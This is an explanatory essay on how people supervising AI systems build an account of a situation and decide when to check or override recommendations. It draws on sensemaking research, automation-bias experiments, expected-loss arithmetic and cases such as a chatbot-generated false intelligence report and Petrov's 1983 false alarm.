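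At 18:00, the bed manager has eleven patients waiting. She thinks they are waiting because the ward round is late. In this version of the example she is wrong, and the cause is that a neighbouring hospital has started sending its ambulances to hers.

| Activity | What the bed manager does |
|---|---|
| Elaborating the frame | Checks the discharge list and finds patients waiting for a doctor's signature |
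| Questioning it | Notices an ambulance crew she does not recognise and wonders why they are here |
| Preserving it | Decides that the crew must be covering for colleagues |
| Comparing frames | Asks what she would see if the extra patients came from somewhere else |
| Reframing | Concludes that they do, and looks again at facts she had dismissed |
| Seeking a frame | Has no explanation that works, and looks for a fact to start from |

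Sieck and colleagues tested the theory on officers in information operations, whose work includes figuring out what local people think and why. In one experiment, 60 people, including members of the public, newly trained officers and officers with field experience, read about a bus that took Serb students to college in Kosovo. US forces had cut the bus's escort from two armoured vehicles to one, and then to a lightly armed guard on board. The number of passengers fell from between 60 and 80 a day to 10 because the students' mothers were not letting them go. Most readers would assume that the students themselves were afraid.

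Only three people suggested that the family was deciding. People with field experience did not know the answer, but they were three to four times as likely as the others to ask why the students had stopped riding or who was making the decision for them, and either question would have led to the answer.

The experiment drew on earlier work by the psychologist Kevin Dunbar. In 1993 he had people use a simulated laboratory to discover how some genes control others, starting from a wrong hypothesis. According to Sieck and colleagues, people who kept looking for evidence for the hypothesis never found the answer, while those who set out to explain the results that did not fit tended to find it.

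Sieck and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether experts also keep an open mind for longer. In a scenario about an Afghan governor of doubtful loyalty, officers with field experience considered an average of 1.4 hypotheses, compared with 0.8 for new officers. But people with more experience were generally more confident that they understood these ambiguous situations, and experts did not keep track of more storylines than novices. The two scenarios included only four recognised experts.

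### Where the theories part

Weick and Klein differ over what makes an account good enough. Weick accepts a plausible story in many cases, because people act on it and learn from what happens. Klein and his colleagues treat a poor fit between frame and data as a reason to question the frame. They also see different dangers, as Weick's firefighters ended up with no account at all, while in Klein's typical case a person keeps a wrong one.

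Weick's remedies are therefore mostly social. One is respectful interaction, in which people report honestly what they see and take seriously what others report. Another is for each member of a group to know the others' roles well enough to take them over if the group breaks up. The bed manager can use one phone call to the ward to examine her evidence, as in Klein's approach, and to compare notes, as in Weick's.

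Plausibility is a weaker test for someone supervising an AI system, because a language model can write a fluent, plausible account of a situation whether or not the account is true. Learning by acting works only when the first mistake is survivable, which rules it out for firing a missile and for some medical treatments.

### How a wrong frame survives

Evidence against a wrong frame tends to arrive as weak signs, one at a time, and rarely as a single decisive contradiction. The person finds an innocent explanation for each sign. Sieck and colleagues call these explanations "knowledge shields". They also collected 14 accounts from coworkers who had got lost while driving, and describe drivers "bending the map", which means explaining away differences between the map and the road. A driver who misidentifies one landmark can then misidentify the next.

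The arithmetic shows why this is a mistake even when every explanation is reasonable. Suppose the bed manager thinks it four times as likely that the ward round is late as that a neighbouring hospital is diverting ambulances. She then notices four things: an unfamiliar ambulance crew, a patient with an address outside the area, a discharge list shorter than she expected, and a ward doctor who says the round finished on time. To keep the sum simple, suppose each sign is twice as likely if the hospital next door is diverting ambulances. Each sign then halves the odds in favour of her frame:

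4 to 1 → 2 to 1 → 1 to 1 → 1 to 2 → 1 to 4

Together, the signs should lower her confidence in the late ward round from 80% to 20%. But if she explains away each sign and returns to 80% before the next one arrives, her confidence never drops below 67%, so she never sees a reason to change her mind.

The calculation assumes that the signs are independent. If the unfamiliar crew brought the patient from outside the area, those two signs should count as one, and the odds end at 1 to 2. Some odd facts also have harmless explanations, and a person who abandoned her frame at the first odd fact would never hold one long enough to use it. She needs a way to keep count of the facts that don't fit.

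### A procedure for the supervisor

The steps below combine Klein's questions with the count. Nobody has tested the combination, though researchers have separately studied methods similar to several of the steps. The figures continue the example of the bed manager's evening.

1. State your own reading before you open the recommendation. She tells a colleague, "The ward round is late, so nobody has gone home." Researchers have tested deciding before seeing advice as a way to reduce overreliance. It also gives her something to compare the tool's answer with.
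2. List what the reading predicts. If she is right, several patients are waiting for a signature, ambulances are arriving at the usual rate of about seven an hour, and beds will start to empty by 18:45.
3. Look for a sign that would be unlikely if the reading were true. A long queue tells her nothing, because she would see one either way. Fourteen ambulances in the past hour would be hard to square with a late ward round, and she can find out in a two-minute call.
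4. Trace each key fact to its origin. She asks who saw it, when, and how it reached the screen. The figure of six empty beds comes from a ward clerk, who typed it in at 17:20.
5. Count independent sources, not documents. The board, the tool's forecast and the evening email all give six empty beds, but all three copied the clerk's entry. That makes one source. A nurse who has just walked round the ward would be a second.
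6. Set a point at which you will drop the frame. She decides that if more than ten ambulances arrive in an hour, or if fewer than two patients have left by 18:45, she will stop assuming that the ward round is the cause. She tells her colleague, who can hold her to it.

Step 6 matters because people can see that something has gone wrong and still carry on. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* describes how the US Navy shot down one of its own jets. At 11:25 a legal officer noticed that what the crew had taken for an enemy missile now showed as friendly on the system. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." According to the Navy's investigation, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. A limit agreed beforehand would have left the crew one less thing to work out in those minutes, provided everyone also knew who would give the order.

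### Story, test, evaluate, plan

Marvin Cohen, Jared Freeman and colleagues developed a similar method in the 1990s for US naval officers who had to judge whether an approaching aircraft was hostile. The Navy had begun funding research on decisions under stress after the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner. Cohen, Freeman and Wolf set out the theory in *Metarecognition in Time-Stressed Decision Making* (1996), and the team later turned it into a four-part routine that officers could learn.

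The officer first builds a story around the assessment, covering what must already have happened if it is true and what should happen next. If the assessment is that an aircraft is attacking, for instance, he has to explain why this aircraft would attack, why it would choose this target and why it would do so now. Then he tests the story against what he knows and tries to explain any conflicts.

The third part, evaluation, deals with people's tendency to explain away signs one at a time. The officer looks at all the explanations he has had to add and asks whether he can believe them together. If the story now depends on too many doubtful assumptions, he builds another. In the final part, planning, he acts on the best story he has but prepares in case it is wrong.

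The method lets people explain away awkward facts, which is realistic because some of those facts are mistakes, but they have to keep a list of the ones they dismiss. The bed manager could explain the unfamiliar crew, the distant address and the short discharge list as three coincidences. Once she reads out all three, the diversion story sounds simpler. If she still cannot be sure, she might approve the oxygen bed for the man with pneumonia and have a portable cylinder ready for the next patient.

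People who like their story may find it hard to see the assumptions they have made. To help with this, Cohen and his colleagues used an exercise in which the officer imagines an infallible crystal ball. It shows that his assessment is wrong, although all the evidence is unchanged, and he has to explain how that could be. When he has an explanation, the crystal ball rules that out too, and he has to find another.

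All this takes time, so the method includes a quick test for whether to think further. The officer asks whether he can afford to wait, whether a mistake would be serious, and whether the situation is unfamiliar or the evidence doubtful. If all three answers are yes, he goes on thinking; otherwise, he acts on his current reading. He repeats the test because the answers can change.

The bed manager can work out the first answer by checking the time. If the man must be in a bed by 18:20 and moving him takes eight minutes, she has until 18:12. She has plenty of time for a two-minute call to ambulance control at 18:00, but not at 18:11. People under pressure often act sooner than they need to, as the hotel-review workers did.

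The weak point of the quick test is its question about unfamiliarity. A person with the wrong frame may mistake an unfamiliar situation for a routine one, and the test will then lead her to act. For irreversible decisions, a safer rule would be to ask only whether there is time and whether a mistake would be serious. That would mean more checks, most of which would find nothing.

### The Chinese ship

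A close call in the US military shows how an AI error can look routine. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

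An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which retells CNN's account, the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

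The military made plans to intercept the ship. CNN, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), reported that two of the four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and a third source said aircraft were in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked into the report and found that the chatbot had misidentified the material. One source called the report "entirely false".

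The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like ordinary intelligence. That format used to be weak evidence that somebody had done the work that normally goes into such a report, but it no longer is, because a chatbot can produce it in seconds.

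Step 4, tracing each key fact to its origin, would have caught the error. The operation depended on one fact, the identity of the cargo. Anyone who asked how the analyst knew it would have traced the claim to the chatbot, and then to the intelligence about the manifest, which a person could read. Officials seem to have done roughly this, but only when aircraft were already flying. If commanders had required somebody to read the underlying intelligence before any aircraft took off, the same check would have happened sooner.

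Counting sources would have helped too. If only the chatbot linked the public information and intercepted signals to nuclear components, that claim had a single source, however many officers received the report. It would still have looked as if two kinds of evidence agreed, because the report drew on both. The first step, reading the material and writing down what it showed before asking the chatbot, might have helped the analyst. It would have helped a commander less, because the commander had only the finished report.

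A mistake could have led to fighting between two nuclear powers, and officials had time to check, since they did so. But the report looked like any other to its readers, so someone who followed the quick test strictly might have answered "no" to the third question and gone ahead.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Published accounts do not explain how the chatbot went wrong, whether the report disclosed the use of AI, who had approved the interception, or what made officials look again. The last gap matters most. Oversight worked, though late, if a standing rule required the check, but if one person happened to be suspicious, the next false report may get through. Schuler adds that, according to CNN, the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying information from AI.

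Step 5 applies to the news coverage as well. Several outlets carried the story, but all relied on CNN, which relied on four unnamed people who may have heard some of it from one another. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. A defence official told the Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports (Ornedo, 2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*), which neither confirms nor denies the story.

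### Petrov's false alarm

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, faced a similar problem with far less time. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty in an early-warning bunker near Moscow when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He could not launch anything himself, but his report would influence the people who could.

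He later explained his reasoning to journalists, including David Hoffman of the Washington Post in 1999. He expected a real American attack to begin with hundreds of missiles, because five would leave the Soviet Union able to strike back. He did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. The ground radars, which worked independently of the satellites, showed no missiles. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket exhaust.

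Petrov did in his head much of what the procedure involves. Before the alarm went off, he had a view of what an attack would look like, and the alarm did not match it. He traced the warning to a system with known weaknesses. He also did not treat the five launch reports as five separate pieces of evidence, since they all came from the same system.

The good outcome makes Petrov's reasoning look stronger than it was. The radars could not detect missiles until they rose above the horizon, so the lack of radar confirmation proved little in the first minutes, and Petrov said afterwards that he had been far from certain. His main argument assumed that the Americans would attack in the way he expected, but a small strike meant to disable the Soviet command would have looked much like what he saw.

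Still, Petrov asked what else would be true if the warning were right. It is not known whether anyone asked that about the Chinese ship before the aircraft took off. Waiting was also riskier for Petrov, because real missiles would have arrived within half an hour. Nothing in CNN's account suggests that the Americans would have lost more than a chance to board the ship by waiting an hour or two.

### AI that supports a person's own reasoning

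The procedure asks the supervisor to do work that most AI tools skip. A typical tool provides an answer, perhaps with an explanation. Designers have tried alternatives that leave the conclusion to the person. Here is how three designs might treat the man with pneumonia:

| Design | What the bed manager sees |
|---|---|
| Recommends an answer | "Bed 14. Suitability 92%." |
| Exposes premises | "Bed 14 has oxygen. Empty since 17:20 (clerk's entry). No infection recorded in next bed as of 16:50." |
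| Supports her own reasoning | She enters "Bed 14, because it has oxygen", and the tool replies, "Have you checked the next bed for infection?" |

With the first design, she has to remember the nurse's call about suspected influenza and connect it with the recommendation. With the second, she can easily see that the call at 17:50 supersedes the entry from 16:50. With the third, the tool prompts her to think about infection even though it has no record of any.

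People seem to learn more from an AI's explanation when it comes without a recommendation. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) ran three experiments in which people made choices about nutrition with a simulated AI. People who got both a recommendation and an explanation chose better than people without help but learned nothing about nutrition, whether or not they first made their own choice. Those who got only the explanation and had to draw their own conclusion chose better and also learned. This matters for Bainbridge's worry about fading skills, since a supervisor who draws her own conclusions keeps practising.

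Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposed a design in which a person names a hypothesis and the system shows the evidence for and against it. In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version with people judging house prices. Participants who used it made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than those who got recommendations, but they were slightly more likely to reject the AI when it was right.

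In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether statements about divisive topics were logically sound. People spotted flawed logic more often when the AI turned its explanation into a question than when it told them what was wrong.

The evidence for AI that builds on a person's own reasoning is thinner. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to make investment decisions with two assistants. One recommended investments, and the other commented on the person's own plan and reasons. The assistant that commented fitted better with people's thinking and led to slightly better decisions. But the one that made recommendations took less effort to use and gave people more ideas they had not thought of, which would help someone fixed on a wrong account of the situation.

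In the experiment most relevant to supervisors, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, had 32 airline pilots handle situations in which they might need to divert to another airport. Some versions of the tool recommended an airport, and some helped pilots keep track of their options throughout the flight, before any emergency. The continuous help let pilots think further beyond the system's information, and they decided faster when they had both the continuous help and the recommendations. This suggests a hospital could combine the two designs, showing the bed manager the state of the wards all evening and giving her a ranked list when she asks for one.

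None of these experiments was designed to put people under acute stress, and judging house prices is very different from judging a missile warning. Showing premises is also useful only if the premises are true. A chatbot that misread a ship's manifest could list its misreading as a fact, and the list might make the error more convincing. To prevent that, each premise would need a link to the original document, and the tool would have to mark what it had inferred. In the case of the Chinese ship, the analyst would then have seen the line about nuclear components marked "inferred", with no link to a source.

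## Deciding whether to accept, check or reject a recommendation

Once a supervisor has her own account of the situation, she has to decide what to do with the AI's recommendation. She can go wrong by accepting a bad recommendation (overreliance) or by rejecting a good one (underreliance). If she becomes more suspicious, she will usually accept fewer bad recommendations but reject more good ones. Telling her to be more critical of the AI therefore doesn't help much until somebody has worked out how much harm each kind of error does and how well she can tell good recommendations from bad ones.

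### When a check is worth its cost

In a hypothetical example, an AI system monitors a turbine at a power station. It classifies a new vibration as harmless and recommends continuing to run the turbine at full load. If the system is wrong and the turbine keeps running, a bearing will fail, costing $1,000,000. If the supervisor shuts the turbine down unnecessarily, the company loses $200,000. She can also ask an engineer to check the vibration data, which costs $10,000 in time and lost output.

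She should check when

p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·M > c

Here p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, d is the detection rate, and L is the loss from acting on an error. f is the chance that checking leads her to override good advice, M is the loss from doing so, and c is the cost of the check. The first term is the expected loss that checking prevents, and the second is the expected loss it causes. The second is easy to forget because a check feels as if it can only help.

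Suppose the system is wrong in 5% of such cases. On a calm shift the supervisor catches 60% of its errors and overrides 2% of its good recommendations:

0.05 × 0.6 × 1,000,000 − 0.95 × 0.02 × 200,000 = 30,000 − 3,800 = 26,200

The check costs $10,000, so on average she comes out $16,200 ahead. Now suppose that alarms are sounding elsewhere in the plant and she has three minutes. She catches only 20% of errors and overrides 5% of good recommendations:

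0.05 × 0.2 × 1,000,000 − 0.95 × 0.05 × 200,000 = 10,000 − 9,500 = 500

A $10,000 check that gains $500 is not worth making. The average loss from each choice, including the cost of any check, looks like this:

| Choice | Calm shift | Under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Accept without checking | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Check, then decide | $33,800 | $59,500 |
| Reject without checking | $190,000 | $190,000 |

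Under pressure, she does better to accept the recommendation without checking it than to check it badly, but she may have other options. If she can run the turbine safely at low load until the alarms are dealt with, and then check properly, the delay is worthwhile as long as it costs less than $16,200. A safe default, such as staying at low load until the next planned inspection, is better than accepting without checking if it costs less than $50,000. If she has neither option, accepting without checking is the least bad choice.

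The same sums show how reliable a system has to be before she can skip the check. On the calm shift, checking has the lowest expected loss of the three choices in the table when p is between about 2.3% and 31%. She should accept at once below that range and reject at once above it. Under pressure, the range shrinks to between 9.5% and 18%. The lower limit is (c + f·M) ÷ (d·L + f·M), so a person who is bad at checking should check only when the system is quite likely to be wrong.

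The rule uses averages, so a company that one broken turbine would bankrupt should not rely on it. It also assumes that catching an error avoids the whole loss. The fall in detection from 60% to 20% is an illustration, and pressure does not always have that effect. For example, a countdown did not make the pathology experts switch from right answers to wrong ones more often.

### Where the numbers come from

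A supervisor cannot estimate p from her own experience if the errors are rare or she never learns the outcome. Sánchez's review of AI in medical diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers compared its alerts with the records of 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had been seeing those alerts one patient at a time, so they were poorly placed to notice a pattern across thousands. The organisation has to measure p for each kind of case and tell its supervisors.

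The supervisor then adjusts the figure for what she knows about this case, such as the nurse's call about suspected influenza in the next bed.

The other two rates, d and f, describe the supervisor, and an organisation can measure them only by testing its own people. Experiments give some idea of their range.

### How often people follow wrong advice

The best-known experiment is the 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the standard categories of cancer risk, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

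Those figures are too alarming to apply directly to a hospital. The study used no real AI system and put no patient at risk, and its 30% error rate was far higher than that of tools in clinical use. It does establish that experience gives only partial protection.

An AI system can also mislead by failing to flag something. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from the National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI. With so few readers, this is early evidence at best.

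More recent results on experience are better. Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 45.3% of cases when the estimate was badly wrong and in 77.3% when it was correct. Residents in their last two years did almost as well with badly wrong estimates (89.3%) as with correct ones (90.7%).

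Experience protected these residents much better than it protected Dratsch's radiologists, perhaps because the residents could check the estimate easily. The report described the lesion in words, and the wrong estimates were between 33 and 80 percentage points away from the right ones. Someone who knows what such a lesion usually means would notice the error at once. A radiologist looking at an ambiguous image has to repeat most of the work to find out whether a suggestion is wrong.

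Sánchez also describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could choose to consult a language model. For one group, the researchers planted serious errors in the model's advice on three of the cases, and that group reasoned less accurately than the other. The course did not prevent this harm, but the trial included no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the harm.

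People who agree with wrong advice would sometimes have made the same mistake without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses on the screen in some consultations and ran in the background in the others, so the researchers could compare the doctors' diagnoses with suggestions the doctors never saw. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion agreed with it 55.8% of the time, while doctors who could not see it reached the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time.

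The 17-point gap could be due to chance, but the comparison matters for measuring overreliance. Without the background condition, an observer would have attributed all 55.8% to the assistant, even though some cases mislead both doctors and AI systems.

The assistant also helped doctors, who had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. However, the doctors working without it were not allowed to look anything up, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

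### Cognitive surrender

Following advice after weighing it is different from following it without weighing it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own reasoning. They contrast it with offloading, as when a person uses a calculator for one step of a problem she is still thinking about. Psychologists commonly divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave propose AI as a System 3 outside the head.

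Shaw and Nave tested the idea with seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each puzzle appeared next to a chatbot that participants could consult. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short justification each time.

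In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with it got 71.0% right when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly. The chatbot users were also more confident, at 77% compared with 65%, and their confidence did not fall significantly as the chatbot gave more wrong answers.

The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, with 450, some earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. Among people who opened the chatbot, the results were:

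| Experiment and condition | Rejected wrong advice | Followed right advice |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20.2% | 92.7% |
| Second, no time limit | 25.4% | 80.3% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 27.7% | 67.4% |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 20.0% | 87.6% |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 42.3% | 92.2% |

The time limit did not make people noticeably worse at rejecting wrong advice, which they already did poorly. It seems to have made them follow right advice less often, though some may have run out of time, and the experiment could not establish that the limit affected responses to right and wrong advice differently. In terms of the rule, this is weak evidence that pressure raises f and no evidence that it lowers d.

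The limit also made a good AI more useful. Without the chatbot, accuracy on a puzzle fell from 46.9% to 32.6% under the limit. Among people who regularly used the chatbot, accuracy under the limit was 71.3% when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

The bonus and feedback reduced both errors, which is rare. Shaw and Nave introduced them together, so it is unclear whether one or both caused the improvement. If it came from the feedback, most organisations will find it hard to reproduce, because a bed manager who approves a transfer may never learn whether another bed would have been better. Seeded errors are an exception, because the organisation can tell her straight away whether she caught them.

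"Surrender" may be too strong a word for some of this behaviour. Shaw and Nave recorded what people answered, so we can't tell from their data whether someone read the chatbot's justification carefully and found it convincing or just copied the answer. The wrong answers were also the ones people tend to give unaided, so some people would have given them anyway. Overall, wrong advice reduced the share of puzzles people solved from 45.8% to 31.5%, a fall of a bit under a third.

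People with the chatbot did better overall, even though it was wrong about half the time. They scored 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, an average of 51%, which is five percentage points above the score for working alone. Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, that surrender can be adaptive, and that the puzzles demonstrate it clearly but don't capture all the ways people use AI.

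### Effort and attitude

Refusing a recommendation usually takes more work than approving it, and the experiments on time pressure left open whether this extra work affects decisions. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes a randomised experiment that varied the work involved in refusing. Its 2,784 participants reviewed labels that an AI had suggested for data. Those who had to correct any error they flagged engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because flagging an error meant more work. A hospital that makes its bed manager fill in a form for every refusal, but lets her approve with one click, should expect the same effect.

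Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors in that experiment. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, in which 295 people judged whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. Among participants whose guidance was labelled as coming from an AI, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Trust in other people made no difference among participants whose guidance was labelled as human.

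But the guidance in Pearson's experiment was right only half the time, so it contained no useful information and people lost nothing by ignoring it. With a good system, the pattern can reverse. In an earlier face-matching study by Carragher and colleagues, people who trusted automation more gained more from the AI's help. Choosing supervisors for their scepticism without first asking how often the system is wrong would therefore be a mistake.

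### Which remedies reduce errors overall

A remedy can make a supervisor more willing to reject any recommendation, which psychologists call a change of threshold, or better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, which they call a change of sensitivity. This change of threshold leads her to reject more wrong recommendations but also more right ones, so whether it helps depends on how harmful it is to accept a wrong recommendation and to reject a right one.

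Telling people how accurate the AI is seems to shift their threshold for accepting its recommendations. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, asked 94 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. The AI was right about 93% of the time throughout, but participants were told its accuracy was 95% in some rounds and 70% in others. When told the higher figure, they were correct more often when the AI was right and less often when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

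A second paper, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), tested three ways of delaying or withholding advice on the same task, using an AI that was right 92.5% of the time.

#### Advice on request

Eighty people could ask for the AI's answer, and they did so for about a quarter of the pairs. Overall, they did no better than when the answer appeared automatically. They asked when they were unsure, and so had little basis for rejecting the answer. When they did not ask, they avoided the AI's errors but also missed its help.

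#### Scores

In the next experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could ask for a score showing how similar the two faces were. They asked for it in about one case in eight, mostly, it seems, when they already doubted the answer. In those cases they agreed with the AI less often, including when it was right, and did worse than when they had not asked. Like a statement of confidence, a similarity score gives the supervisor nothing she can check against the photographs.

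#### Deciding first

In the last experiment, 86 people gave their own answer and saw the AI's only if the two differed. They could then change their answer. Their final answers were 93.2% correct, which was marginally above the AI alone but not significantly better than when they saw the advice from the start.

People who had committed to a right answer rarely changed it to a wrong one. But on about a quarter of the pairs that the AI got wrong, they had already made the same mistake, so they saw no disagreement and never took a second look. They did worse on the AI's errors than people who saw its answer immediately. The results on the AI's errors rest on only three such errors per person in each condition.

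The rates from these experiments can be used in the turbine example, with p at 5% and the same losses as before. Only the rows within each pair are comparable, because matching faces is easier than solving the puzzles.

| Condition | d | f | Gain per check, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, no bonus or feedback | 0.20 | 0.12 | −$13,600 |
| Puzzles, bonus and feedback | 0.42 | 0.08 | $6,300 |
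| Faces, advice shown at once | 0.72 | 0.06 | $24,400 |
| Faces, own answer first | 0.62 | 0.04 | $23,000 |

Deciding first lowered both rates and left the gain roughly unchanged. People who checked as badly as the unpaid puzzle solvers would lose the power company money, even if the checking itself cost nothing.

The best argument for deciding first is that an answer that takes a few seconds shows a supervisor which recommendations deserve a proper check. In the face experiment, people's first answers differed from the AI's on about 15% of pairs. The AI was wrong on 36% of those pairs and on only about 2% of the rest. But people switched to the AI's answer in only 44% of disagreements, although it was right in 64%.

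Agreement with the tool is weaker evidence for the bed manager than agreement was for people comparing photographs, because she and the tool often rely on the same source. A first answer can also bias later judgements. Shaw recommends forming one's own answer before consulting an AI, but his experiments with Nave did not test this.

#### Explanations

An explanation should help a supervisor only if it gives her something to verify, like the time of the bed tool's last infection entry, and many explanations do not. Sánchez points out that common methods for explaining a prediction produce an approximation after the fact, that different methods can contradict one another on the same prediction, and that a persuasive explanation may raise trust in wrong output as much as in right output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, also concludes that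 explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It adds that people defer more when advice is harder to verify.

In an experiment on nutrition choices by Buçinca and colleagues, summarised by Kokje and colleagues, people relied less on wrong AI advice when the explanation did not simply appear alongside it. The results combine several designs, including one that showed the explanation only on request, so it is unclear which of them helped.

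### The case for overriding less

There is a good case that people override recommendations too often, although much of the research on automation bias starts from the worry that they accept too many.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two, but better than the person alone when the person was.

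In a trial that Sánchez reviews, Goh and colleagues asked 50 physicians to reason through difficult written cases. Some had only ordinary reference material, while others also had GPT-4. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken, scored 92% on its own. The researchers suggested that physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but did not test these explanations.

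The gap has since widened. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO in *Science*. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, describes how the system simulates a panel of clinical experts and works towards a diagnosis step by step. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that it was 83% accurate on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. The figures were 80% and 47% on more typical emergency cases.

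If we assume for simplicity that the system's mistakes on the hard cases are unrelated to the physicians', only the system is right in 53% of cases and only the physician in 6%. A physician who kept her own diagnosis at every disagreement would reject almost nine correct diagnoses for each correct one she kept. This would do more harm than good even if following a wrong diagnosis from the system were five times as harmful as dismissing a right one.

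The study has limits. Park Jeong-min (2026), in the Korean news report *"Better Than a Doctor"*, notes that specialists or teams would normally handle such cases, but the study used generalists for comparison. It was also a simulation and, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out, did not establish what happens to patients. It compared the system with physicians working without it, so it did not measure how well a physician supervises the system. Even with these limits, the gap was 47 points, and a generalist who disagrees with such a system on a hard case should suspect her own answer first.

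The strongest reply is that these studies measure accuracy, which gives equal weight to accepting a wrong recommendation and overriding a right one, although in much supervised work one error is worse than the other. Suppose a supervisor checks 1,000 recommendations about turbines, of which 50 are wrong. She catches 30 of the errors but wrongly overrides 38 good recommendations. Accuracy falls from 95% to 94.2%, so by this measure she has made the system worse. But she has prevented $30 million in turbine damage, at a cost of $7.6 million in needless shutdowns and $10 million in checks, which leaves the company $12.4 million better off.

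This reply holds only when the losses are very unequal and the supervisor can catch a fair share of the errors. It fails for the puzzle solvers, who caught one error in five.

People and AI also work well together when the person can check the AI's output with little effort. Sánchez reviews a Swedish breast screening trial of 105,934 women, in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard system of two readers. The reading workload fell by 44%. Sánchez suggests that radiologists can inspect a marked spot on an image in moments, while a diagnosis in fluent prose takes about as much work to verify as to reach. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits both the screening trial and the disappointing result with GPT-4.

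### When to defer

Deferring is right when the system is rarely wrong on this kind of case and the supervisor has no relevant information that the system lacks. It can also be right when she has doubts but cannot resolve them in time, unless delaying or using a safe default would be less harmful than risking a wrong recommendation. At the power station, if the system were wrong in only 1% of cases, she should accept its recommendation whether the shift is calm or frantic.

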